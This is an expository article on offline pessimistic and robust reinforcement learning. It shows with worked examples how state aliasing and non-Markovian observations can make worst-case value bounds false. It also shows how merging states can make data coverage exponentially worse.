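# State aliasing and non-Markovian observations in pessimistic and robust reinforcement learning

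## What pessimistic guarantees assume about the state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to choose a sequence of actions when each action earns some reward and affects which situations come up later. Most of the field aims for a high expected reward. Pessimistic and robust methods aim for a dependable one by choosing the rule of action that does best under the least favourable model that fits the evidence. They offer a guarantee that the rule will do at least as well in reality as in that worst case. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, trace the demand for such methods to settings such as clinical trials, online teaching and customer relations, where people are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build, and learning by trial and error can do harm. Methods for these settings therefore have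 to learn from records of past decisions.

Pessimistic guarantees are theorems about states. A state is a description of the situation for which, given the state and the action, the past does not help predict what comes next. Recorded data seldom come with any assurance that their entries meet this condition. A chart, a sensor reading or a learned summary may describe two situations identically even though what follows them differs, which is known as state aliasing. When this happens, the theorems' assumption about the state is false.

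### States, values and what the agent sees

Someone looking after a houseplant decides each morning whether to water it. If the moisture around the roots and that decision together determine how the plant fares today and how likely each moisture level is tomorrow, then root moisture is a state. The problem would be a Markov decision process (MDP) if the carer could see the moisture. An MDP has sets of states and actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a starting distribution, and a transition kernel $P$, where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) lists among the model's assumptions that the current state and action fully specify the distribution of the next state, which is called the Markov property.

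A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. "Water when the roots are dry" is a policy that depends only on the current state. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average from a given starting state:

$$V^{\pi,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}$ is the average over trajectories in which $\pi$ chooses the actions and the next states are drawn from $P$. The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ makes later rewards count for less. Values can be computed one step at a time, because a state's value is the expected sum of the current reward and the discounted value of the next state. This one-step calculation is called a backup.

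In practice nobody sees the roots. The carer sees the surface of the soil, which is an observation, and what they have to go on is the history: every surface they have looked at and every choice they have made. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this. A hidden state still moves according to $P(s'\mid s,a)$, but the agent receives only an observation $o$, with probability $O(o\mid s)$. If the agent knows $P$ and $O$, it can condense the history into a belief state $\mu$, the probability of each hidden state given everything seen and done so far. After action $a$ and new observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives

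$$\mu'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s')\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s).$$

The sum gives the probability of each hidden state before the agent looks, and the factor in front adjusts it for what the agent then sees. Suppose the surface looks dry on 30% of mornings when the roots are soaked and on 90% when they are dry. A carer who watered yesterday might start with a 0.9 chance that the roots are soaked, and would lower it to 0.75 on seeing a dry surface. One who has neglected the plant and started at 0.5 would lower it to 0.25. Both see the same surface, but they should probably act differently. The belief and the full history are therefore both states, but the observation alone is not. The number of possible histories grows quickly, however. With two kinds of surface and two actions, ten mornings allow $4^{10}$ histories, over a million.

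An offline dataset records the observation, action and result at each step while an earlier policy, called the logging policy, chose the actions. The goal is to learn a better policy from this data without experimenting.

### The guarantee in a robust MDP

For the moment, let the notebook record root moisture itself. The observed frequencies still give only an estimate of $P$. Robust methods therefore work with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ of kernels, for instance all those whose transition probabilities lie within some margin of the observed frequencies, with a wider margin where the notebook has fewer entries. The robust value of a policy, in the form that Wang, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions*, use, is its value under the worst kernel in the set. If the true kernel $P_0$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, then

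$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V^{\pi,P}(s)\;\le\;V^{\pi,P_0}(s)\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and state }s.$$

The guarantee holds because a minimum cannot exceed any of the numbers it is taken over. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ usually depends on random data, so the guarantee is probabilistic. In an exercise, Grand-Clément states that if the data come from one fixed kernel, the policy with the best worst case over $\mathcal{P}$ achieves at least that worst case with a probability no smaller than the probability that $\mathcal{P}$ contains the kernel. With a 95% confidence set, the guarantee therefore holds with probability at least 95%.

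For general ambiguity sets, even convex ones, it can be NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case return of one fixed policy falls below a given number. The proof Grand-Clément presents links this problem to that of finding a closed route through a network that visits every node once. Restricting the shape of the set avoids this difficulty. Suppose the carer does not know how fast the potting mix drains. Fast drainage is bad when the roots are dry and good when they are soaked. A real pot has one drainage rate in both cases, so nature, the imagined opponent who picks the worst model, must trade one case off against the other. A rectangular set removes this link. Under s-rectangularity, $\mathcal{P}=\times_s\,\mathcal{P}_s$, nature chooses separately for each state and may assume fast drainage for dry roots and slow drainage for soaked ones. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, $\mathcal{P}=\times_{(s,a)}\,\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$,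 nature chooses separately for each state and action, so the rate may also depend on whether the carer waters or waits that morning. Wang and colleagues credit the (s,a) version to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, both in 2005, and the s version to Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013.

Separate choices are what allow backward computation. In the (s,a) case the best robust value $V$ solves

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

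The inner minimum involves one state, one action and one next-state distribution $p$. Each application of the right-hand side to a guess for $V$ multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If nature's best choice in one state restricted its choice in another, solving these minimisations separately could produce a combination of choices outside the set. Under s-rectangularity the recursion still works, but nature picks the transitions for all actions in a state together, and the best reply may be to randomise between actions. Both rectangularity conditions can make the lower bound more cautious, because enlarging a set of possible transition models to a rectangular one keeps the bound valid but can lower it and never raise it.

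### The guarantee from penalised data

Offline pessimism obtains a lower bound without specifying a set of kernels. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider $K$ logged episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. They start with a case where several actions are equally good and the data contain one of them only once. That action may look best because of a single lucky draw, and a rule that picks the action with the highest observed average will then choose it.

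The remedy is to subtract a penalty. Write $(\mathbb{B}_hf)(s,a)$ for the true backup at step $h$: the expected reward for $a$ in $s$ plus the expected value of $f$ at the next state. Write $\widehat{\mathbb{B}}_h$ for the same quantity estimated from the data. The penalty $b_h(s,a)$ has to be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, for all states, actions and steps at once,

$$\big|(\widehat{\mathbb{B}}_h\widehat V_{h+1})(s,a)-(\mathbb{B}_h\widehat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\;\le\;b_h(s,a).$$

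Working back from the last step, the algorithm scores each action by

$$\widehat Q_h(s,a)=(\widehat{\mathbb{B}}_h\widehat V_{h+1})(s,a)-b_h(s,a),$$

cut off at zero below and at the largest attainable reward above. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest score, and $\widehat V_h(s)$ is that score. Whenever the penalty covers the error, no score exceeds the true backup of the next step's estimate. At the last step nothing follows, so the score is at most the true expected reward. One step earlier it is at most a true expected reward plus an estimate that is already too low, and so on to the beginning. Hence

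$$\widehat V_1(s)\le V_1^{\hat\pi}(s),\qquad V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\mid s_1=s\big].$$

The inequality on the left guarantees that the learned policy is worth at least its computed value. The one on the right bounds the loss, which is how far the learned policy's value falls below that of the best policy $\pi^*$. The average $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}$ runs over the states and actions that $\pi^*$ would visit in the true MDP, so large penalties elsewhere don't affect the bound. Jin, Yang and Wang show that with finitely many states a suitable penalty is a constant divided by $\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+1}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ counts the logged visits. When the data cover the best policy well enough, the loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

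The usual measure of "well enough" is the coverage coefficient, also called the concentrability coefficient. Jiang and Xie define it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of (discounted) time that $\pi$ spends taking $a$ in $s$, and $d^D(s,a)$ is the share of the data with that state and action. A coefficient of 5 means that nothing the policy does is more than five times rarer in the notebook than in the policy's own life. If the policy would spend half its time on some state and action, at least a tenth of the entries concern them; among 1,000 entries that makes 100, and the penalty there is about a tenth of the constant. A coefficient of infinity means that the policy does something the notebook does not contain at all.

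### Three uses of the Markov property

Both guarantees assume a single kernel $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ that does not depend on the past or on who chose the action. The penalty argument compares an average over logged visits with the true backup, so a single true backup must exist. Jin, Yang and Wang call this condition compliance. It requires that, given everything in the data up to that point, the next reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, and follow the distribution of the underlying MDP. The logged actions may still be adaptive or even adversarial, and the logger may improve the policy while collecting data.

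Pessimistic guarantees are much stricter about what the notebook leaves out. Suppose it records whether the soil surface is dry instead of root moisture, and the carer lifted the pot to feel its weight before deciding whether to water but never wrote that down. The entries that read "surface dry, watered" then come almost entirely from mornings when the roots were dry too, so watering looks excellent. A successor who waters whenever the surface is dry will drown the plant. The problem can arise even if the carer went by the surface alone. A carer who watered generously would leave more soaked roots under dry surfaces than one who watered sparingly. Their notebooks would therefore show different frequencies for what follows "surface dry, watered", however many years each covered, because those frequencies depend on the carer as well as the plant.

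The Markov property enters again when probabilities of whole trajectories break up into products of such kernels:

$$\Pr(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_H)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting distribution. Any process can be factored in a similar way if each term may depend on the entire history. Under the Markov property, the terms depend only on the latest state and action, so pieces from different episodes can be combined. For example, a good first week from one episode and a good second week from another are evidence about a two-week sequence that nobody in the data experienced. Jiang and Xie show how much this reduces the data needed, using a problem with one state and two actions. The logger tosses a coin to choose each action, and the policy under evaluation always takes the same action. Importance sampling, which reweights complete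 logged sequences and ignores states, needs sequences that match the policy at every step. Over 30 steps, only one sequence in $2^{30}$, about a billion, does. Coverage of states and actions requires only that the action occur often enough, and the coefficient is 2. Importance sampling also works in partially observed problems, provided the logger's choices depended only on what the record contains, but the amount of data it needs still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

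The Markov assumption also makes memory unnecessary. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy that uses the history. Grand-Clément argues that whatever a history-dependent policy does at a given moment, its expected backup is an average, over actions, of quantities that depend only on the current state, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. The argument fails when observations are not states, as the two carers with beliefs of 0.75 and 0.25 show. The $\pi^*$ in the loss bound then represents, at most, the best policy without memory, and a policy that uses the history could do better.

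In robust problems, the Markov property alone does not guarantee that memoryless policies are optimal. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, two actions lead from a starting state, one to a good state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state that gives no reward, after which the process returns to the start. The ambiguity set contains two kernels, which differ in which action is the good one. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin every time and guarantees a return of $\tfrac12\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. A policy that tosses the coin only once, then repeats the action if it led to the good state and switches otherwise, guarantees $\gamma\big(\tfrac12+\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^2)\big)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ these returns are about 2.37 and 4.29. Both kernels are Markov, but the past is useful because it reveals which one applies. If the set also contains all mixtures of the two, it includes a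 kernel under which both actions are equally likely to succeed. The past is no help under that kernel, so memory no longer improves the guarantee. In general, memoryless policies suffice for closed, convex s-rectangular sets, and for closed (s,a)-rectangular sets even without convexity.

### A true kernel outside the set, and no true kernel at all

The premise "the true kernel lies in the set" can be false in two ways. In the milder one, a kernel of the form $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ governs the process, but the set misses it. The margins may have been too narrow for the number of entries, or the process may have changed after data collection ended, for example because someone moved the plant to a brighter window. The theory accounts for misses due to sampling error, since $\xi$, or the missing 5% of a 95% set, is the chance of one. More data help against sampling error, and wider margins help against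 both problems. The widest possible set contains all kernels, so it always includes the true one, and its bound is valid but usually worthless.

With aliased observations, no single transition kernel over observations is correct. Watering a dry surface has different effects one day after the last watering than after a week of neglect, and one entry $P(\cdot\mid\text{dry},\text{water})$ cannot describe both. The logged frequencies still converge, typically to an average of the two distributions weighted by how often the previous carer's habits led to each situation. As the count grows, the penalty shrinks and the ambiguity set tightens around this average, which may be wrong in every situation. More data of the same kind then make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate, and merging just two situations is enough to put the computed "lower bound" above the true value.

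Wider margins can still help if they cover the ways transitions can depend on history. Suppose an (s,a)-rectangular set, defined over observations instead of states, contains the true next-step distribution after every possible history. The worst-case recursion then gives a lower bound on the value of any policy that depends only on the current observation, because the one-step inequality holds at every step regardless of what came before. The required width depends on how much the past can reveal about the next step beyond what the current observation reveals, which visit counts don't measure.

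## A small decision problem in which merging two situations breaks the guarantee

A pessimistic bound can be false even in a problem with only two steps and two hidden situations. In this constructed example, an agent begins each episode by going left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to situation A, while going right gives no reward and leads to situation B. The agent has no choice at the second step, and the episode ends with a reward of 0 from A or 1 from B. The total reward is therefore 0.5 for going left and 1 for going right. The log records both A and B as x.

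### The bound with unlimited data

Suppose the logging policy went left in 20% of the episodes. In the other 80%, it went right, reached x and received a reward of 1, so x appears to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. An analyst who treats x as a state adds 0.8 to the first action's reward, which makes left worth 1.3 and right worth 0.8.

The penalty that Jin, Yang and Wang subtract does not prevent this, because it shrinks as the counts grow. In the table, the penalty applies at both steps with a constant of 10, and the logged frequencies are assumed to equal their expected values.

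| Episodes in the log | Lower bound for left (true value 0.5) | Lower bound for right (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 1.30 | 0.80 |

With 1,000 episodes, the bound for left still holds, but only because the penalty is large. With 10,000, the bound is almost twice the true value. Left has the higher score throughout. The coverage coefficients don't reveal the problem either. They are 5 for always going left and 1.25 for always going right, so the log has plenty of entries for everything either policy does.

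Checking the model against the log would not reveal the error either. The model predicts an average return of 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.9 for the logging policy, which equals the average return of the logged episodes. It also predicts that always going left would raise the average return to 1.3, but the true average would fall to 0.5.

### How the logging policy sets the average

Write $h$ for a history that ends in observation $x$, and $P(x'\mid h,a)$ for the true probability that $x'$ follows when the agent then takes action $a$. As the log grows, the frequencies for $x$ and $a$ approach

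$$\bar P_\beta(x'\mid x,a)=\sum_{h\text{ ending in }x} w_\beta(h\mid x,a)\,P(x'\mid h,a).$$

Here $\beta$ is the logging policy, and the weight $w_\beta(h\mid x,a)$ is the share of logged visits to $x$ with action $a$ that had history $h$. The example has two such histories, with weights 0.2 and 0.8, which lead to a payment with probability 0 and 1, respectively. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) uses a weighted average of this form to build an MDP from merged histories, whatever process generated them.

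The same average appears in reinforcement learning without pessimism. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, study Q-learning, which learns the value of each action through one-step backups. They prove that if the learner treats observations as states and follows a fixed policy that keeps trying every action, its estimates converge to values in which each hidden state is weighted by how often that policy visits it. In an MDP, by contrast, the policy followed while learning doesn't affect the limit, as long as it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The paper also discusses an earlier example, from Richard Sutton, that closely resembles the left/right example. Two observations lead to the same third observation with no immediate reward, but only one of them reliably leads to a reward of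 2 a step later. One-step learning gives the first two observations the same value.

If the logger goes left with some other probability $q$, then x appears to yield $1-q$, left scores $1.5-q$ and right scores $1-q$. The score for left is too high unless the logger always goes left, and the score for right is correct only if the logger always goes right, so no log gives both values correctly. Collecting new data after the switch doesn't help. An agent that goes left 99% of the time and explores otherwise will produce a log in which left scores 0.51 and right 0.01, so the analyst will see no reason to stop preferring left.

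The estimate can also be too low, by an amount that grows with the length of the episode. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) constructs a problem of $H$ steps in which a hidden factor stays favourable only as long as the agent keeps choosing one particular action. That action pays 1 in a good observed state. While the factor is favourable, the action always leads back to the good state, but after a single deviation the chance of reaching it drops to $1/H$ at every step. Choosing the action every time earns $H$. The logger ignored the hidden factor and tossed a coin to choose each action, so the share of episodes in which the factor is still favourable halves at each step. Even with unlimited data, the standard one-step estimate for the policy that always chooses the action is at most $2\log H+9$. This is a valid lower bound, but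 for long episodes it is a tiny fraction of the policy's real value.

Some mergers are harmless. The merged descriptions may still have the Markov property, and Hutter proves that merging can be harmless even when they don't, provided the merged histories agree in their values and best actions. In the left/right example, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so the merger fails both conditions.

### Letting nature change what x pays

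A robust analyst might let nature lower the figure of 0.8 by up to $\rho$. Left then scores $1.3-\rho$ and right $0.8-\rho$. The bound for left becomes true only at $\rho=0.8$, where nature can remove the whole payment at x. No value of $\rho$ changes the choice, because x contributes the same amount after either action. Left beats right by 0.5 in every model that treats x as a state, but right is actually better by 0.5.

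This is consistent with the robust guarantee, which *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) states only for admissible kernels. For a smaller $\rho$, there is no admissible kernel under which left earns only 0.5.

Nature could instead choose the weights in the average. Petrik and Subramanian (2014), in *RAAM*, do this for an analyst who merges states deliberately and still has samples that tell them apart. Nature may shift the weights on the merged states away from the analyst's guess by a total of at most $\omega$, counting both increases and decreases. With $\omega=0$ the weights stay fixed, and with $\omega=2$ nature may put all the weight on the worst state. Petrik and Subramanian prove that the robust return does not exceed the true return if nature's permitted weights include the proportions in which the evaluated policy visits the merged states. A policy that always goes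 left visits only A, so nature must be able to change the weights on A and B from 0.2 and 0.8 to 1 and 0. This adds 0.8 to A and takes 0.8 from B, so $\omega$ must be at least 1.6. This is the same threshold as $\rho=0.8$, because moving 0.8 of the weight from B to A lowers the expected payment by 0.8.

### A condition that keeps the bound true

The bound still holds in general under a covering condition, which requires the set $\mathcal{P}_{x,a}$ to contain the true distribution $P(\cdot\mid h,a)$ of the next observation for every history $h$ that the evaluated policy can produce and every action $a$ it may then take. Here $x$ is the last observation in $h$. To shorten the notation, let the reward $r(x,a,x')$ depend on the next observation $x'$. In the example, $x$ then leads to one of two final observations, "paid" or "unpaid".

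Take a policy $\pi$ that depends only on the step and the current observation. Its robust value over $H$ steps comes from the recursion

$$L_t(x)=\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid x)\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{x,a}}\sum_{x'}p(x')\big[r(x,a,x')+\gamma L_{t+1}(x')\big],\qquad L_H(x)=0.$$

Let $V_t(h)$ be the true expected return of $\pi$ from history $h$ onward. The claim is that $L_t(x)\le V_t(h)$ for every reachable history $h$ ending in $x$. At step $H$ nothing remains to earn, so both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds at step $t+1$, and write $hax'$ for the history $h$ followed by action $a$ and observation $x'$. Then

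$$\begin{aligned}
V_t(h)&=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid h,a)\big[r(x,a,x')+\gamma V_{t+1}(hax')\big]\\
&\ge\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid h,a)\big[r(x,a,x')+\gamma L_{t+1}(x')\big]\\
&\ge L_t(x).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces the true future value with its lower bound, using the claim at step $t+1$, which holds for every $x'$ that can actually follow. The third line holds because the minimum is over a set of distributions that includes $P(\cdot\mid h,a)$. Repeating the argument back to the first step proves the claim. The proof never requires two histories with the same last observation to share a distribution.

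In the example, the set for x must contain a payment probability of 0 to cover the history that began with left, and a probability of 1 to cover the history that began with right. A set that contains only probabilities of 0.8 or less does not contain 1, but its bound for right still holds. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because a distribution outside the set does no harm if it is better for the agent than the worst one inside.

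Grand-Clément analyses an opponent who may pick a new distribution from the set for the current state and action after every history. A process that meets the covering condition is one of this opponent's options. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular and compact, a policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case return against this opponent as against one who fixes a single kernel at the start. History dependence therefore adds no caution beyond what is needed to make the set wide enough. For planners whose policies do use the past, *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) runs the same kind of recursion over a tree of histories, with a separate copy of the set for the current state and action at each history. Letting nature choose separately for each history changes nothing in the left/right example, since it would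 pick the lowest payment on both branches.

The argument fails without rectangularity. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and one action, and the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. One kernel always sends the agent to the first state, the other always sends it to the second, and the ambiguity set contains both kernels and all their mixtures. If the process starts in the first state and alternates between the two kernels, the state changes every time and the agent earns nothing. Every step follows a kernel in the set, yet with $\gamma=0.9$ the worst single kernel in the set gives a return of about 4.99. A rectangular set would also include the kernel that sends the agent from the first state to the second and from the second back to the first, and would correctly give a worst case of zero.

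### A true bound and a wrong choice

A false bound and a wrong choice are separate failures, and either can occur without the other. At $\rho=0.8$ the left/right analyst has true lower bounds of 0.5 for left and 0 for right, but makes the wrong choice by going left. If left returned 1.2 instead of 0.5, going left would be correct, but the analyst who trusts the figure of 0.8 would claim a lower bound of 2.0 for it and get 1.2.

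The proof of the main theorem by Petrik and Subramanian starts from an inequality that limits what a true bound can cost. Let $L(\pi)\le V(\pi)$ for every policy under consideration, let $\hat\pi$ have the highest lower bound, and let $\pi^*$ have the highest true value. Then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*).$$

The loss is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower bound. For right that gap is 1, so the inequality allows a loss of up to 1, and the actual loss is 0.5. Petrik and Subramanian bound the gap in terms of $\varepsilon$, the smallest error made by assigning a single value to each group of merged states. With fully adversarial weights the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $4\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for fixed weights. At $\gamma=0.9$ these are $20\varepsilon$ and $360\varepsilon$. The improvement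 is large when the merged states are nearly alike. Here A and B have values of 0 and 1, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and even the smaller bound exceeds the largest possible loss in the problem.

The analyst could do better by using the mixture formula as a constraint. Let x pay with probability $a$ after left and $b$ after right. To match the log, $0.2a+0.8b$ must equal $0.8$, so $a$ can be anything between 0 and 1, but $b$ cannot be lower than 0.75. The worst cases are now 0.5 for left and 0.75 for right. Both bounds are true, and right has the higher one because the range of possible payoff probabilities at x is no longer the same after both actions.

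### Remembering the first action

The simplest repair is to replace x with two descriptions, "x after left" and "x after right". The first always pays 0 and the second always pays 1, so the descriptions are states. With unlimited data, left then scores 0.5 and right scores 1. In the log, the payment always depends on the first action, so a test for that dependence would have revealed the need to split x. Averaging the total payment over episodes that began with the same action also gives 0.5 and 1. Singh and colleagues note that averaging over whole paths finds the correct values in problems that end in an absorbing goal state.

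Only the analyst needs the extra memory here, because "go right" is a memoryless policy and the agent has no choice to make at x. In another problem that Singh and colleagues describe, the agent has to remember. Two hidden states look the same but have different correct actions, and the reward at each step is $R$ for the correct action and $-R$ for the other. An agent that sees the state earns $R/(1-\gamma)$. One that always takes the same action at best earns $R$ once and $-R$ on every later step, for a return that is $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ lower. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the returns are 10 and −8. Choosing actions by coin toss raises the average return to 0, and alternating between them, which requires remembering only the last action, earns at least 8.

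Remembering more splits the data into smaller groups. With 10,000 episodes and the same penalty as before, "x after left" has 2,000 visits, compared with 10,000 for the merged x. The lower bounds become 0.28 for left and 0.78 for right. Both are valid and in the right order. With 1,000 episodes they are 0 and 0.29, so the choice is already correct. Ambiguity sets defined on histories extend this repair to longer problems, but it becomes more demanding because the number of histories grows rapidly.

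## Merged states can make good data coverage exponentially bad

Splitting x into two descriptions fixed the left/right example because each new description still had plenty of visits. In a problem with millions of possible states, most states appear in the log at most once, so an analyst has to pool records from different states to estimate anything. Analysts often base this pooling on a value class, a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions that each assign a value to every state and action. If all the candidates agree on two states and neither state appears in the log more than once, then neither the class nor the log gives the analyst a reason to treat those states differently.

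Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pooling of this kind can make the amount of data needed to evaluate a policy grow exponentially with episode length, even when the log covers everything the policy does. They study off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of one fixed policy from data gathered under another. They assume realizability, meaning that the true action values $Q^\pi$ of the evaluated policy belong to $\mathcal F$. Pooled states therefore have the same true values, unlike A and B in the left/right example.

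With unlimited data, this makes the pooling as harmless for evaluation as the mergers Hutter describes, because an average of equal values does not depend on the logger's weights. The pooling does harm by increasing the amount of data the calculation needs.

In 2021 Xie and Jiang found an algorithm that requires only realizability and a stronger kind of coverage, called pushforward concentrability, under which no single transition may lead to a state much more often than that state appears in the log. In 2022 Foster and colleagues proved that realizability and ordinary coverage are not enough in general, but their proof used unusual logs, some of which included states that no policy can reach, while others showed only the first two steps of an episode. This left open whether realizability and ordinary coverage are enough when the log consists of complete episodes from a single logging policy.

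### Coverage in the merged model

Jia and colleagues divide an episode into $H$ layers, one per step, each with its own states. They then partition the states of each layer into blocks. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the share of layer-$h$ records with state $s$ and action $a$, and suppose that the evaluated policy $\pi$ takes the same action throughout a block. The merged model moves from block $\phi$ to block $\phi'$ in the next layer with probability

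$$\bar P(\phi'\mid\phi)=\frac{\sum_{s\in\phi}\mu_h(s,\pi(s))\sum_{s'\in\phi'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))}{\sum_{s\in\phi}\mu_h(s,\pi(s))}.$$

$\bar P$ is the expected share of logged visits to $\phi$ that led to $\phi'$, counting only visits in which the logger took the policy's action. The figure of 0.8 for x came from the same mixture, weighted by the logger's behavior.

Starting from the true initial distribution and applying $\bar P$ layer by layer gives $\bar d_h(\phi)$, the probability of finding the policy in $\phi$ at layer $h$ according to the merged model. The aggregated coverage coefficient is the ordinary one with the policy's visits in the merged model in place of its true visits:

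$$\bar C_\varepsilon=\max_h\;\max_{\mathcal I}\;\frac{\sum_{\phi\in\mathcal I}\bar d_h(\phi)}{\sum_{\phi\in\mathcal I}\sum_{s\in\phi}\mu_h(s,\pi(s))}.$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is any set of blocks in layer $h$ that the policy visits with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in the merged model. Rarer sets can be ignored because errors there hardly change the estimated value.

Jia and colleagues use a problem with few states to explain why such ratios determine how much data is needed. Suppose the policy reaches some state $s^*$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, and the reward there is either $+1$ or $-1$. The analyst cannot tell which until the log contains $s^*$ with the policy's action, which takes about $1/\mu(s^*,\pi(s^*))$ records on average.

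### Three states per layer

The central example has three states in each layer and two actions. Action 1 moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3. Action 2 keeps the agent in its current state with probability ½ and otherwise sends it to state 3. Once in state 3, the agent stays there under either action. An episode begins in state 1 with probability $(H-1)/2H$, in state 2 with probability $1/2H$, and in state 3 with probability ½. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, while the logging policy takes it with probability $1/H^2$. States 1 and 2 form one block and state 3 forms the other.

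The evaluated policy leaves the first block quickly. Wherever it starts, it is in state 3 from the third layer on. In the merged model, it stays in the first block much longer, as shown by the following figures for $H=20$, calculated from the transitions layer by layer.

| Layer | Evaluated policy in the first block, in reality | Evaluated policy in the first block, in the merged model | Logged episodes in the first block |
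|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0 | 8.6% | 0.0001% |

The two models start to differ after layer 2. By then, every episode of the evaluated policy that is still in the block is in state 2 and about to leave. But about 95% of the logged visits to the block at layer 2 are to state 1, from which action 1 leads to state 2, which is also in the block. The merged model wrongly applies the logger's proportions to the evaluated policy at this layer and every later one.

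For general $H$, Jia and colleagues show that the log contains state 1 at least $(H-1)/3$ times as often as state 2 in every layer. The merged model therefore keeps the policy in the block with probability at least $(H-1)/(H+2)$ per layer, so the block's share at layer $h$ in that model is at least $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac{H-1}{H+2}\big)^h$. At the last layer, this bound is 2.7% for $H=20$ and levels off near 2.5% as episodes get longer. In the log, however, the block's share at layer $h$ is at most $2^{-(h-1)}$, because twice the share of episodes in state 1 plus the share in state 2 falls by at least half from one layer to the next under any policy. At layer 20, this bound is 1.9 in a million, and the exact share is 0.99 in a million.

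The ordinary coverage coefficient stays moderate because no policy can remain in the block much more often than the logger does. No policy visits any state more than $8H$ times as often as the logger, and the logger's low probability of taking action 1 contributes another factor of $H^2$, so the coefficient is at most $8H^3$ for every policy. The aggregated coefficient is at least $2^{H-7}$, which first exceeds $8H^3$ at $H=24$. Both bounds are loose, and at $H=20$ the actual coefficients are already about 14,000 for ordinary coverage and 34 million for aggregated coverage.

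### From coverage to sample size

Jia and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every method needs more data when the aggregated coefficient is large. From any transition model, partition and log distribution, they build a family of evaluation problems with nearly the same ordinary coverage. In each problem, the value class has only two functions, and one of them is correct. Any method that achieves accuracy $\varepsilon$ on the whole family needs on the order of $\bar C_\varepsilon/\varepsilon$ records for at least one of the problems, up to logarithmic factors.

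The construction replaces each state with a large set of variants that behave alike. Almost no variant appears twice in the log, and the two candidate functions give the same values to all variants in a block, so the analyst cannot tell which variants belong together. Three extra states per layer and suitably chosen rewards make the true values agree within each block. The theorem, applied to the three-state example, yields problems with ordinary coverage of order $H^3$ that require at least $2^{cH}$ records, for some constant $c>0$, at any accuracy up to $\varepsilon=1/15$.

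Each record in these problems is a separate step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, with no link to the rest of the episode. With complete episodes, one could identify the problem, and hence the policy's value, from the distribution of the state two steps later given the two actions in between.

Jia and colleagues close this loophole by replacing each layer except the last with $K$ copies. In the first $K-1$ copies, action 1 leaves the state unchanged and action 2 replaces it with a fresh draw from the log's distribution for that layer. The last copy works like the original layer. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so its value stays the same. The logging policy chooses either action with equal probability in each of the first $K-1$ copies and acts as before in the last. With $K=11$, it takes action 2 at least once with probability $1-2^{-10}$, or 99.9%,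 and a single fresh draw makes the later layers independent of the earlier ones. A complete episode then gives hardly more information than a collection of separate steps, while the ordinary coverage coefficient at most doubles.

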